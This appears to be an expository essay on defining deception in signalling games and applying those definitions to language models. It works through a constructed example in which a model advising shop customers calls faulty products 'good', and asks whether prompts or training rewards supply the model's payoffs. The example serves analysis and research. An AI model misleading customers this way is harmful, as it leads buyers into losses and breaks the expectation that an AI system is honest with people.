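# Attributing payoffs and strategies to language models in game-theoretic definitions of deception

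## What is a signalling game, and how does a language model fit into one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. In one of its standard models, the signalling game, a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver who doesn't, and the receiver then acts. Economists use the model to work out when a seller's praise carries information, and biologists do the same for animal displays. Both have also used it to define deception, and researchers now apply those definitions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Applying them requires knowing how the sender picks its messages across different situations and, in many versions, what it stands to gain. These facts are usually easy to guess for a human seller, but it is much less clear what they would be for a language model, or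 where to look for them.

Sobel (2019) uses a simple version of the game in *Lying and Deception in Games*. Chance picks a *state* of the world, θ, with probability P(θ). The sender observes the state and sends a *message*, m. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and takes an *action*, y. Each player then gets a *payoff* (or utility), a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. A player's utility function assigns a payoff to every possible outcome. If the payoffs depend on the state and the action but not on the message itself, the game is one of *cheap talk*. Messages in such a game are free, non-binding and impossible to check directly. A warranty is not cheap talk, because it costs the seller more if the product breaks. Advice from a chatbot is usually close to cheap talk.

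The sender's *strategy*, σ(m | θ), gives the probability of sending each message m in each state θ the sender may observe. This includes states that never occurred, so a single conversation, which shows one message in one state, reveals very little of the strategy.

A receiver who knows the strategy can work out how much a message should change their mind. The receiver's probabilities for the states after hearing the message are the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule gives them:

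$$\mu(\theta \mid m) = \frac{\sigma(m \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \sigma(m \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The numerator is how often this state and this message occur together, and the denominator is how often the message occurs at all. If the sender never sends the message, the denominator is zero and the rule is undefined.

The formula contains no payoffs. Theorists use payoffs earlier, to predict the strategy from which the posterior is calculated. They usually assume payoffs for both players and look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each player is doing as well as possible given what the other does, and in which the receiver's beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule.

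### The product adviser

A constructed example makes the parts concrete; no real shop or experiment lies behind its numbers. An adviser tells a buyer whether a product is good or faulty. Half of all products are good. The adviser always says "good" of a good product, and says "good" of a faulty one with probability 0.6. Out of all encounters, the four combinations then have these shares:

| | Adviser says "good" | Adviser says "faulty" |
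|---|---|---|
| Product is good | 0.5 | 0 |
| Product is faulty | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The buyer hears "good" in 80% of all encounters. In 50% of all encounters, the buyer hears "good" and the product is good, so the buyer's posterior probability that the product is good after hearing "good" is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. After hearing "faulty", that probability is 0.

The buyer gets +1 for buying a good product, −1 for buying a faulty one and 0 for walking away. After the adviser says "good", buying gives an average payoff of 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25, so the buyer buys. After "faulty", buying would certainly give −1, so the buyer walks away. Over all encounters, the buyer averages 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Without an adviser, the average would be 0 whether the buyer bought or walked away. With an adviser who never called a faulty product good, it would be 0.5. Listening to this adviser therefore helps the buyer, even though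 three in eight of the products bought are faulty.

More generally, if the adviser calls a faulty product "good" with probability q, the buyer's posterior probability that the product is good after hearing "good" is 1/(1 + q). This falls from 1 when q is 0 to 0.5 when q is 1, at which point the word carries no information. The buyer's best choice is still to buy whenever q is below 1.

The posteriors don't depend on the dictionary meaning of "good". If the two words were swapped throughout and the buyer adjusted, every posterior would be the same. Sobel proves more generally that relabelling the messages of any cheap-talk equilibrium gives another equilibrium. The buyer's knowledge of the 0.6 does matter. A trusting buyer who took "good" at face value would put the probability at 1, yet make the same purchase. A posterior therefore depends on the receiver's beliefs about the sender, and purchases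 don't always reveal those beliefs.

The example gives all the buyer's payoffs but not the adviser's. It stipulates the 0.6, and the 0.625 would be the same whatever the adviser gained or lost by a sale.

That omission matters when deciding whether the false "good" is deceptive. *Intentional deception* requires the sender to aim at causing a false belief. *Functional deception* depends on what a signal does or is for, and doesn't require the sender to have beliefs or intentions. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) takes this distinction from the study of animal communication and adopts a functional definition, because ascribing intent to AI systems is difficult and may remain so. A later survey, *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), also adopts a functional definition. Both definitions still depend on payoffs, because the receiver's response has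 to benefit the sender (at least potentially, in the survey's case), and an adviser with no payoffs has nothing that could count as a benefit. Neither definition can therefore settle whether the example, as it stands, involves deception.

### How a language model produces a message

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given all the text so far, it computes a score for every token it could produce next, and the scores determine a probability distribution. A further step selects one token, the program adds it to the text, and the whole computation runs again on the longer text. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, writes the chain as token history, model state, token scores, token selection and next token. If c stands for everything in front of the model before its reply begins, the probability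 of a whole reply is a product of such steps:

$$\Pr(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \Pr(t_k \mid c,\, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

The program usually selects a token by sampling, so that a token with probability 0.6 comes up about six times in ten, but it can also take the top-scoring token every time. Suppose a language model replaces the adviser. After a description of a faulty product, it gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "faulty" 0.4, and after a description of a good product it is practically certain to output "good". With sampling, it behaves exactly like the adviser in the example. With the top-scoring rule, it outputs "good" for every faulty product, and the buyer's posterior drops from 0.625 to 0.5, even though the model itself hasn't changed. A strategy in the game's sense therefore belongs to the model together with its selection rule, a setting chosen by whoever runs it.

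Many current systems write out their working before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over a hundred independent experts, calls this "chain of thought". The model generates the tokens of the working in the same way as those of the answer, and the answer depends on them. This makes the strategy harder to calculate but doesn't change what it is. The probability of "good" becomes the total probability of all the workings that end in "good".

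The probabilities come from training. In *pre-training*, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. In *post-training*, they adjust it further, often by reinforcement learning, which gives outputs a numerical score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may reflect human judgements or an automatic check of mathematics or code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a refined version of one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the model learned to imitate in pre-training.

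Finally, there is the *system prompt*, text that a developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives a short early example, in which a few hidden lines introduce a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent and show two sample questions with their answers, so that the most likely continuation of the user's own question is an answer to it. Present-day system prompts can be mundane. The legal-affairs site Lawfare quotes a line from the one for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 about leaving out bullet points and bold type when a user asks for minimal formatting.

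Most of the game has an obvious counterpart. The shop's system prompt might contain the result of an inspection, "passed" or "failed", along with an instruction to advise customers. The state reaches the model as that line of text, the model's reply is the message, and the customer is the receiver. Anyone with access to the model can estimate its strategy by running the prompt a thousand times with each result and counting the replies. Nobody can test a human seller this way, because the seller remembers the last question and cannot be returned to the same starting point.

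Someone has to decide which replies count as "good" before counting them. A model might write that the product is a solid choice for the price, or that most customers seem happy with it. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025), a paper on cybersecurity, objects that the finite message spaces of classical signalling games cannot capture the richness of natural language. The objection seems manageable for the product adviser, since a reader can sort most replies into "buy" and "don't buy". It is stronger when a reply misleads through emphasis or omission.

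### Three gaps

The classical method starts from payoffs, but no one has specified a language model's payoffs. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), which models phishing attacks as a game between players that use language models, lists the reliance on predefined utility functions among the limitations of the classical approach. In its own game, however, the modeller still writes a utility function for each player, and the language models supply the reasoning and the moves. This is a sensible way to study phishing, but it doesn't show what, if anything, the language model itself gains.

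One could look for a model's payoffs in the reward used in training or a goal stated in the prompt, but neither is labelled as the model's own utility. Developers' published intentions don't specify its payoffs either. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The company wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave, and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An instruction to help customers choose is not a payoff function, because it leaves open how many misled customers a sale is worth. An equilibrium calculation would need a number of that kind.

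**The model's preferences may not be stable.** Numbers written into the adviser's blank column would be useful only if they held from one conversation to the next. If the model favours the sale over the satisfied customer when a question is worded one way, and the reverse when it is worded another way, no single utility function over those two outcomes fits both choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that general-purpose AI systems produce inconsistent outputs even for identical or similar inputs. This is evidence against a stable utility function, but it is weaker than it looks, because sampling alone can make replies to an identical prompt differ while the model's scores stay the same. The adviser with the fixed rate of 0.6 likewise sometimes calls a faulty product "good" and sometimes "faulty". A systematic reversal between two prompts that differ only in wording or in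 the order of the options would be a more serious problem.

**The rule from state to message depends on the whole prompt.** In the signalling game, the strategy's only input is the state. A language model's input is the entire prompt, so σ(m | θ) becomes σ(m | θ, c), where c now stands for everything in the prompt apart from the state (the inspection result): the other instructions, the earlier turns, the persona the model has adopted and the customer's phrasing. In the constructed case, suppose the shop adds a sentence about never losing a sale, and the rate of false praise rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The posterior after "good" should then be 1/1.9, or about 0.53. If the shop instead adds a sentence about customers relying on candid advice, and the rate falls to 0.1, the posterior should be about 0.91. The model, the products and the word the customer hears are the same in both cases, and the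 customer doesn't see which sentence is in the system prompt.

This last gap is more serious than the missing payoffs in one respect. Bayes' rule doesn't use payoffs, so someone who had no idea what the adviser gained could still calculate 0.625. But they would need σ, which they can't specify without knowing which prompts to count as the adviser's situation.

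## What must be known about a sender before its message counts as deceptive?

Some definitions of deception require only the information used to calculate the buyer's 0.625. Others also require payoffs, so whether a false "good" counts as deceptive can change with the payoffs, even if the adviser says the same thing to the same buyers.

Sobel distinguishes lying, deception, damage and bluffing, which people conflate in everyday talk. Of the four, lying takes the least information to establish and bluffing the most.

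### Lies and inferior beliefs

Whether a message is a lie depends only on its accepted meaning and the true state. Sobel assumes that for every set of possible states, there is a message whose accepted meaning is that the true state belongs to that set. The message is a lie if the true state lies outside the set. For example, "good" means that the product is good, so saying it of a faulty product is a lie, regardless of how the buyer interprets it or who profits. Strictly, what matters is the sender's belief about the state. In the game, the sender observes the state, so its belief is correct, but an adviser that misread the inspection result would be mistaken rather than lying.

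Many philosophers also require an intention to deceive. Sobel leaves it out and cites an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, whose subjects judged eight stories, one for each combination of three features: whether the statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, and the speaker's disbelief mattered most. That supports Sobel's emphasis on belief, although intention evidently matters somewhat in ordinary usage too.

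Deception, in Sobel's sense, concerns what the receiver ends up believing. Informally, a message deceives if it leaves the receiver further from the truth than another available message would have done. Precisely, a message m is deceptive in state θ if there is another message n for which

$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho$$

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, ρ is a belief that gives the true state probability 0, and the belief after n gives the true state a positive probability. The belief after m is therefore a mixture of the belief after n and ρ, and it gives the true state a lower probability than the belief after n does.

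When the adviser calls a faulty product "good", the buyer assigns probability 0.375 to the product being faulty and 0.625 to it being good. Had the adviser said "faulty", the buyer would have been certain that it was faulty. Setting p to 0.375 and ρ to certainty that the product is good reproduces the buyer's actual belief, so the false "good" is deceptive. A true "good" produces the same belief but isn't deceptive, because the adviser's only other message, "faulty", would have made the buyer's belief less accurate.

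Sobel proves that the definition is equivalent to a condition on ratios. The beliefs after m and n must differ, and

$$\frac{\mu(\theta \mid m)}{\mu(\theta \mid n)} = \min_{\theta' :\, \mu(\theta' \mid n) > 0} \frac{\mu(\theta' \mid m)}{\mu(\theta' \mid n)}$$

In words, replacing n by m multiplies the true state's probability by a factor no larger than the factor for any other state that n left open. If the receiver follows Bayes' rule and the sender uses both messages, one can substitute the formula for the posterior into these ratios. The prior probabilities cancel, which leaves a condition on the sender's strategy:

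$$\frac{\sigma(m \mid \theta)}{\sigma(n \mid \theta)} \le \frac{\sigma(m \mid \theta')}{\sigma(n \mid \theta')} \quad \text{for every } \theta' \text{ with } \sigma(n \mid \theta') > 0$$

So whether 1% or 99% of the shop's products were faulty, the false "good" would still be deceptive. The adviser's payoffs don't matter either.

Sobel describes deception informally as a deliberate attempt to induce incorrect beliefs, and he treats μ as the sender's own view of how the receiver will interpret each message. But the formula has no separate term for either deliberateness or the sender's view, so someone who knows how buyers actually respond could fill in μ without attributing any expectations to the adviser. They would then be using Sobel's formula without his interpretation of it. This seems reasonable for a language model, but it shows only what the message does to the buyer's beliefs, not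 whether the deception was deliberate.

### Why the strategy still matters

A rational buyer's posterior belief depends on the adviser's strategy, so two advisers can say the same false word about the same faulty product with only one of them counting as deceptive.

Suppose an adviser calls good products "excellent" and faulty ones "good". By the accepted meaning, every "good" is a lie, but a buyer who knows the habit correctly concludes that the product is faulty. Sobel calls inflated claims that everyone discounts "puffery", and they don't deceive. Now suppose an adviser calls every product "good". If the buyer would ignore anything the adviser said, even "faulty", no message changes the buyer's beliefs and none can be deceptive. But if the buyer would take "faulty" seriously, calling a faulty product "good" is deceptive. Records of this adviser's conversations can't show which is true,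 because the adviser never says "faulty".

A literal-minded buyer, whom Sobel calls credulous, instead conditions on the accepted meaning of the message and ignores how the adviser uses it. The table gives the probability that each kind of buyer assigns to the true state, "faulty", after the adviser calls a faulty product "good".

| The adviser's habit | Rational buyer | Literal buyer |
|---|---|---|
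| Says "good" of all good products and 60% of faulty ones | 0.375, deceptive | 0, deceptive |
| Says "good" of everything | 0.5, not deceptive if the buyer would also ignore "faulty" | 0, deceptive |
| Says "excellent" of good products and "good" of faulty ones | 1, not deceptive | 0, deceptive |

If a buyer takes every message literally, we can judge whether a message is deceptive without knowing the sender's strategy. This is appealing for language models, whose strategies vary with the prompt. But it makes deception hard to distinguish from lying, because any lie leaves a credulous buyer with a completely inaccurate belief. Presumably only some real buyers are credulous, and Sobel discusses models with this kind of mixed audience. In such models, a single message can deceive part of its audience.

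True statements can also deceive. If the adviser could tell the buyer that a product had failed its inspection, but instead says something true but vaguer, the buyer's beliefs end up less accurate than they could have been. Sobel counts this as deception because his definition compares each message with the other available messages, rather than with what the receiver believed beforehand.

### Damage and bluffs

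Whether a message is damaging depends on the receiver's payoffs. It is damaging in a given state if another message would have led the receiver to an action worth more to them in that state. The false message "good" leaves the buyer 1 worse off than "faulty" would have, because after "faulty" the buyer would have walked away and received 0.

If faulty products are worse, so that buying one gives −2, then buying after "good" averages 0.625 − 0.75 = −0.125, and the buyer does not buy whatever the adviser says. The false "good" shifts the buyer's beliefs as before and is still deceptive, but it does no harm.

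Regulators may reasonably care more about damage. The US Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception requires a practice to have a material impact on the consumer, and Sobel notes that this puts the agency's concept closer to his "damage" than to his "deception". He also shows that if exactly one action is worth anything to the receiver in every state, then for any deceptive message, another message would have served the receiver at least as well. Receiver payoffs are therefore part of the argument for his definition of deception, even though the definition doesn't include them.

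Whether a message is a bluff depends on the sender's payoffs, because a bluff is a deceptive message that the sender would have had reason to replace if the receiver had known the state. Sobel's standard example is poker, where betting heavily on a weak hand would be foolish if the opponents could see the cards.

An adviser on commission who calls a faulty product "good" is not bluffing if talk is free. If the buyer already knew that the product was faulty, there would be no sale whatever the adviser said, so the adviser would have no reason to prefer a different word. Sobel proves on these grounds that equilibria of cheap-talk games contain no bluffs. The false "good" becomes a bluff if it must come with a certificate that costs the adviser 0.1, because the adviser would save the 0.1 by saying "faulty" to an informed buyer. Identifying a bluff therefore requires knowing what each message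 costs to send, as well as the commission rate.

### The same words with a different payoff

In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms defined deception partly in terms of payoffs. He wanted a definition to cover fireflies and even bacteria, so he couldn't rely on intentions. On his account, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender systematically sends such misinformation in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

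Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, set out a formal version. The information that message m carries about state θ is

$$I(m,\theta) = \log_2 \frac{P(\theta \mid m)}{P(\theta)}$$

A signal is misinformative if its value is negative for the true state or positive for a false one. For the false "good", the value for the true state is log₂(0.375/0.5), or about −0.42 bits. To decide who benefits, Skyrms compares each player's payoff with what that player would have got if the receiver had known the state for certain.

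The buyer's side of this comparison is fixed, but the example left the adviser's payoffs blank. Here are two ways of filling them in for a faulty product:

| | The adviser says "good" and the buyer buys | The buyer knows the product is faulty and walks away |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | −1 | 0 |
| Adviser with a commission of 1 per sale | 1 | 0 |
| Adviser whose payoff equals the buyer's | −1 | 0 |

An adviser who earns a commission gains from the false message "good" while the buyer loses, so the message is deceptive. If the adviser has the buyer's payoff instead, both lose, and the same message is only misinformation. The strategy, the posteriors and the purchases are identical in both cases, so an observer with a perfect record of every conversation would still need to know the adviser's payoff to tell them apart.

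Neither payoff explains the 0.6 rate of false praise. An adviser on commission would earn more by praising more of the faulty products, since the buyer keeps buying as long as that rate is below 1. An adviser with the buyer's payoff would do best never to praise them. But Skyrms's conditions don't require the sender's strategy to maximize its payoff.

### When the sender gains by accident

Skyrms's definition has been criticized on this last point, among others. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis (2017) agree with him that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that the sender benefits from sending, but they argue that his formal definitions of "misleading" and "benefits" have serious flaws.

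Their counterexample to Skyrms's account of misleadingness is a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, each with probability 1/3. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. You have learned something true, but the probability of one false location has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, so on Skyrms's account you have received misinformation. The rule has a stranger consequence when evidence arrives in steps. Suppose the first state is the true one, and the probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) and then to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each step raises the probability of a false state, so each counts as misleading, even though the two steps together are an improvement because they raise the probability of the true state and lower the probabilities of both false ones.

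Fallis and Lewis propose calling a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They don't choose between the several rival measures of accuracy. With two states, as in the product adviser example, the choice makes no difference, because the probabilities become less accurate whenever the true state's probability falls, as it does here from 0.5 to 0.375.

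Fallis and Lewis's test uses the receiver's earlier belief as its baseline, so it can disagree with Sobel's. For example, an adviser might say "read the reviews" for 10% of good products and 30% of faulty ones, and say "faulty" only of faulty products. If half the products are faulty, a buyer who hears "read the reviews" about a faulty product raises their probability that it is faulty from 0.5 to 0.75. The message informs the buyer under Fallis and Lewis's test but deceives them under Sobel's, because "faulty" would have raised that probability to 1.

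Fallis and Lewis object that Skyrms's measure can count a sender as benefiting when it has made a mistake. In one of their games, a misleading message brings the sender 4, compared with 0 from a fully informed receiver, so Skyrms counts it as beneficial. But the sender could have received 12 by sending an uninformative message, and the messages it actually sends in that state bring it 4.5 on average. In the evolutionary model that Skyrms himself uses, messages with below-average payoffs become rarer, so the misleading message is becoming rarer and nothing explains why the sender is using it. In another of their games, Skyrms's condition wrongly excludes a misleading message because it brings the sender 5, less than the 10 that an informed receiver would have brought. The average payoff in that state is only about 2.9, however, so the message is spreading, and Fallis and Lewis count it as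 deceptive.

In their repaired version, the benefit must be of a kind that makes the misleading signal no accident. They give no single formula for this, but a signal might qualify because it belongs to an equilibrium or because its payoff reinforces it. The adviser on commission qualifies in the second way, since a false "good" earns 1, while the adviser's answers about faulty products earn 0.6 on average. If the adviser had the buyer's payoff instead, a false "good" would earn −1 against an average of −0.6, so learning or selection would tend to remove it. These verdicts match Skyrms's, but they also assume that the adviser's payoffs have some influence over what it goes on saying, which can't be established just by writing a number in the payoff column.

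Fallis and Lewis also don't require the receiver to be worse off, partly because people tell white lies for the hearer's benefit and partly because the receiver's loss doesn't explain why the sender misleads. Suppose the shop refunds faulty products in full, so the buyer ends up with a payoff of 0, while the adviser keeps the commission. Suppose also that a buyer who knew about the fault wouldn't buy, even with the refund on offer. The false "good" is then deceptive by Fallis and Lewis's definition but not by Skyrms's.

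Under Fallis and Lewis's stricter notion of misleadingness, one kind of firefly mimicry does not count as deceptive. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. At equilibrium, the signal raises the probability of a mate and of a predator in the same proportion and rules out the possibility that neither is nearby. Fallis and Lewis accept that it is therefore not deceptive. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, objects that biologists regard this type of mimicry as a core example of deception. I think one surprising result is not enough to reject a definition, but this one is a serious problem for a theory meant to cover animals.

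### Comparing a sender with other senders

All of these definitions treat the buyer as someone who knows this particular adviser's habits. Often a receiver knows only how advisers behave in general. McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, therefore builds the population of senders into his definition. As Fallis and Lewis present it, a sender misuses a message in the true state θ if two inequalities hold:

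$$P(\theta \mid m \text{ from this sender}) > P(\theta \mid m \text{ from the population})$$

$$P(\theta' \mid m \text{ from the population}) > P(\theta' \mid m \text{ from this sender}) \quad \text{for some false } \theta'$$

When a sender misuses a message, a receiver who relies on the population average underestimates the probability of the true state and overestimates that of a false one. McWhirter also keeps Skyrms's payoff conditions, so misuse is deceptive only if the sender gains and the receiver loses.

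Whether the adviser on commission is misusing the word "good" depends on how its colleagues use it, even when the adviser's own strategy and payoffs stay the same. If the colleagues praise only 10% of faulty products, a product they call "good" has a 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, chance of being faulty. The chance is 0.375 when this adviser says it, so the adviser is misusing the word, and a buyer who relies on the average across advisers will be far too confident. If the colleagues praise 60% of faulty products, as this adviser does, the adviser is no longer misusing the word. If they praise 90%, this adviser's "good" is more trustworthy than most.

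Fallis and Lewis object that, under McWhirter's definition, a population of senders who all mislead in the same way could never be deceiving anyone. McWhirter claims in his dissertation, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, that the definition does allow universal deception in equilibrium. Given the inequalities above, this could happen only if each sender departs from the average in its own way. For a language model, the definition also raises the practical problem of choosing the population, which might consist of other models, human sales staff, or whatever the customer has dealt with before.

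### Fair arrangements with deceptive messages

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez uses a game from Skyrms's own discussion to argue that definitions that use both players' payoffs don't single out exploitation. The game has three equally likely states and three actions, and each cell gives the sender's payoff followed by the receiver's.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
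| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players agree about state 3, but in states 1 and 2 the sender wants action 3 while the receiver wants the action that matches the state. Martínez describes a compromise with three messages, in which the receiver responds to each message with the action of the same number. In state 1 the sender uses message 1 with probability 0.3 and message 3 with probability 0.7. In state 2 it uses message 2 with probability 0.7 and message 3 with probability 0.3. In state 3 it always uses message 2. The sender's average payoff is about 7.3 and the receiver's is about 9.3, each halfway between what that player gets under the sender's favourite arrangement and under the receiver's.

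Message 3 nevertheless meets every one of Skyrms's conditions when the sender uses it in state 2. It lowers the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 0.3. The sender gets 10 instead of 2, and the receiver gets 8 instead of 10. Martínez adds that the message is misleading by Fallis and Lewis's test on all three of the accuracy measures he tries. But two people designing a communication system together, with equal concern for both, might choose this arrangement. He concludes that one should judge the whole pattern linking states to actions before calling anyone manipulated.

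Martínez doesn't reject Skyrms's definition of deception, only the hostile description that usually accompanies it, and this seems the right way to read the example. Poker players accept a game that includes bluffs, and the bluffs still deceive. Martínez also notes that none of the fairer arrangements is an equilibrium, so at least one player could gain by departing from the compromise. Like the poker players, a buyer in the shop might sensibly accept this adviser rather than have none, since the advice is worth 0.2 per encounter on average. Each false "good" would still be deceptive by Sobel's definition, and by Skyrms's too if the adviser earns a commission.

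### Deception without a winner

Artiga and Paternotte go further than Fallis and Lewis and remove gains and losses from the definition. They point out that a human lie may help both parties, help either one at the other's expense, or, if told out of spite, hurt both. They see no reason to define deception in general more narrowly.

A functional account separates deception from error without relying on the sender's payoffs or intentions. On this account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured them because they pump blood. A designer's intention can also give an artefact such as a screwdriver its function, even if nobody has ever used it. A state or signal is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, or to keep someone from acquiring a piece of information, and it does lead to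 misinformation. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it mistakenly thinks a predator is near misinforms the others without deceiving them, because causing misinformation isn't why such calls exist.

The adviser example gives neither the adviser's payoffs nor its history, and under this account we need the history to tell whether its message is deceptive. If the shop's owner wrote the adviser's script so that buyers would take faulty products for good ones, the false "good" is deceptive, even if the shop loses money on every sale. If the adviser misreads 60% of the failed inspections, the false "good" is an error. The 0.6 and the buyer's posterior are the same in both cases. Payoffs may still help explain how the signal came about, since selection works through them in the biological cases, but the sender need not gain anything now.

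Birch thinks this account counts too many signals as deceptive. Sometimes a sender has fewer signals than states to report and has to use one signal for two states. This ambiguous signal raises the probability of a false state along with the true one, so under Skyrms's notion of misinformation it could count as deceptive, however helpful it is. Artiga and Paternotte leave open which notion of misinformation to use, and they could avoid the problem by adopting Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test, but they would then face the difficulty with the fireflies.

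Birch's own proposal sets two conditions for a signal to be deceptive. First, it must trigger a behaviour that the receiver has only because that behaviour is beneficial in some other situation, which the signal makes more probable. Second, selection must have maintained the sender's strategy partly because of the payoffs from that response. His example is the pied babbler, a southern African bird. Adults give a "purr" call when they bring food, and the young learn to approach. After an alarm, adults use the same call without food to draw fledglings away from a predator. Birch classes this call as deceptive even though the fledglings benefit. The buyer's response meets the first condition, since buying when the adviser says "good" benefits the buyer only if the product is good. Whether the false "good" is deceptive would then depend on whether sales of faulty products have helped maintain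 the adviser's strategy.

Krstić has extended functional analysis to human deception, while Ward and colleagues build intention into their definition for AI systems.

### The inputs compared

The table lists what someone must supply to apply each definition. "Sender's beliefs" covers both what the sender believes the state is and what it expects the receiver to conclude.

| Definition | Sender's strategy | Sender's payoffs | Receiver's payoffs | Sender's beliefs |
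|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel: lie | No | No | No | Yes, about the state |
| Sobel: deception | Yes for a rational receiver, no for a literal one | No | No | In his interpretation, but not as a separate term in the formula |
| Sobel: damage | Only to work out the receiver's response | No | Yes | As for deception |
| Sobel: bluff | As for deception | Yes, including the cost of each message | Yes, to predict what an informed receiver would do | As for deception |
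| Skyrms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fallis and Lewis | Yes | Yes, with a reason why the gain makes the signal no accident | Only to predict the response | No |
| McWhirter | Yes, and the population's | Yes | Yes | No |
| Artiga and Paternotte | Yes, if probabilities define misinformation | No, but the signal's history or a designer's intention | No | No |
| Birch | Yes | Only as part of the history of selection | Yes, to explain the response | No |

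## Can payoffs written in the prompt, or the reward used in training, count as the model's own?

Skyrms's definition of deception and several of the others require a number for what the sender gains. For a language model, that number could come from any points the prompt states for each outcome, the reward the developer used in training, or the interests of the companies that build and use the model. It could also come from the effects of the model's replies that training favoured, much as natural selection favours traits that help an animal reproduce.

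These sources can give different payoffs for the same message. Suppose the shop in the product adviser example uses a language model as its adviser and earns a commission of 1 on every sale. The system prompt sets the adviser's score equal to whatever the customer gains or loses. The model's developer trained it on ratings from people who bought nothing and preferred upbeat answers. The model calls a faulty product "good", and the customer buys it.

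| Source of the payoff | What the false "good" brings | Verdict under Skyrms's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the prompt | −1, against 0 if the customer had known | Misinformation only |
| Training reward | A higher mark than "faulty", whatever the customer does | None, because the marks attach to words and not to purchases |
| What training selected for | Approval of an upbeat tone, in which sales played no part | Misinformation only |
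| The shop's interests | 1, against 0 if the customer had known | Deceptive |

The shop's gain is the easiest to establish, because shops keep accounts. If we use that gain, the shop is the sender and the model is its instrument, like a leaflet that praises every product, so the model needs no gain of its own. But the shop's profit doesn't always meet Fallis and Lewis's requirement that the gain make the misleading signal more than an accident. If the model misreads inspection results and the shop never checks, the shop profits from an error. If the shop notices the extra sales and keeps the model because of them, its profit helps to explain why the false praise continues. The developer's interests may also differ from the shop's, since customers who feel cheated may stop trusting the developer's models.

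### The training reward

In reinforcement learning, developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, called the reference model. Let x stand for the whole prompt, including the inspection result, and let m be a reply. Training then looks for the reply probabilities π that maximise

$$\sum_m \pi(m \mid x)\,r(x,m) \;-\; \beta \sum_m \pi(m \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(m \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m \mid x)}$$

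The first term is the average reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. The positive number β sets the price of moving. The solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor that rises with the reward:

$$\pi^*(m \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m \mid x)\,e^{r(x,m)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

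Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,m) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(m \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the reply. Anyone with both models and β could therefore recover the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, by measuring how much training raised or lowered the probability of each reply. This method is exact only if training reached the optimum, which real training at best approximates.

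The formula seems to supply the number that the adviser lacked. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model called 20% of faulty products "good". Training tripled that rate to the adviser's 60% and halved the rate of "faulty" from 80% to 40%, so the reward for "good" exceeded the reward for "faulty" by log(3/0.5), or about 1.79. Now suppose the reference model called 90% of faulty products "good". The same calculation gives −1.79, so the reward must have favoured "faulty". Both histories end with an adviser that praises 60% of faulty products, so nobody could tell from the finished adviser alone whether training had encouraged false praise, as in the first case, or discouraged it, as in the second.

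Even if a reward has the right history, it isn't a payoff in the signalling game's sense. A cheap-talk payoff depends only on the state and the receiver's action, whereas the reward depends on the prompt and the words of the reply. If raters scored "an excellent choice" higher than "good", the two replies would get different rewards even if the customer bought the same product after either, so no function of the product's condition and the purchase could reproduce the difference.

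The same problem arises when the marks come from sales. Suppose the developer trained the model on simulated customers, who bought after "good" but not after "faulty", and gave it 1 for each sale. "Good" earned 1 and "faulty" earned 0. Those marks combine the value of a sale with the customers' trust. If customers stopped listening, a sender who valued only sales would have no reason to prefer either word, but a list of marks for texts would stay the same. Skyrms's test depends on this kind of change in how customers respond, because its baseline is a fully informed customer. Applying the test would require the rule that turned sales into marks.

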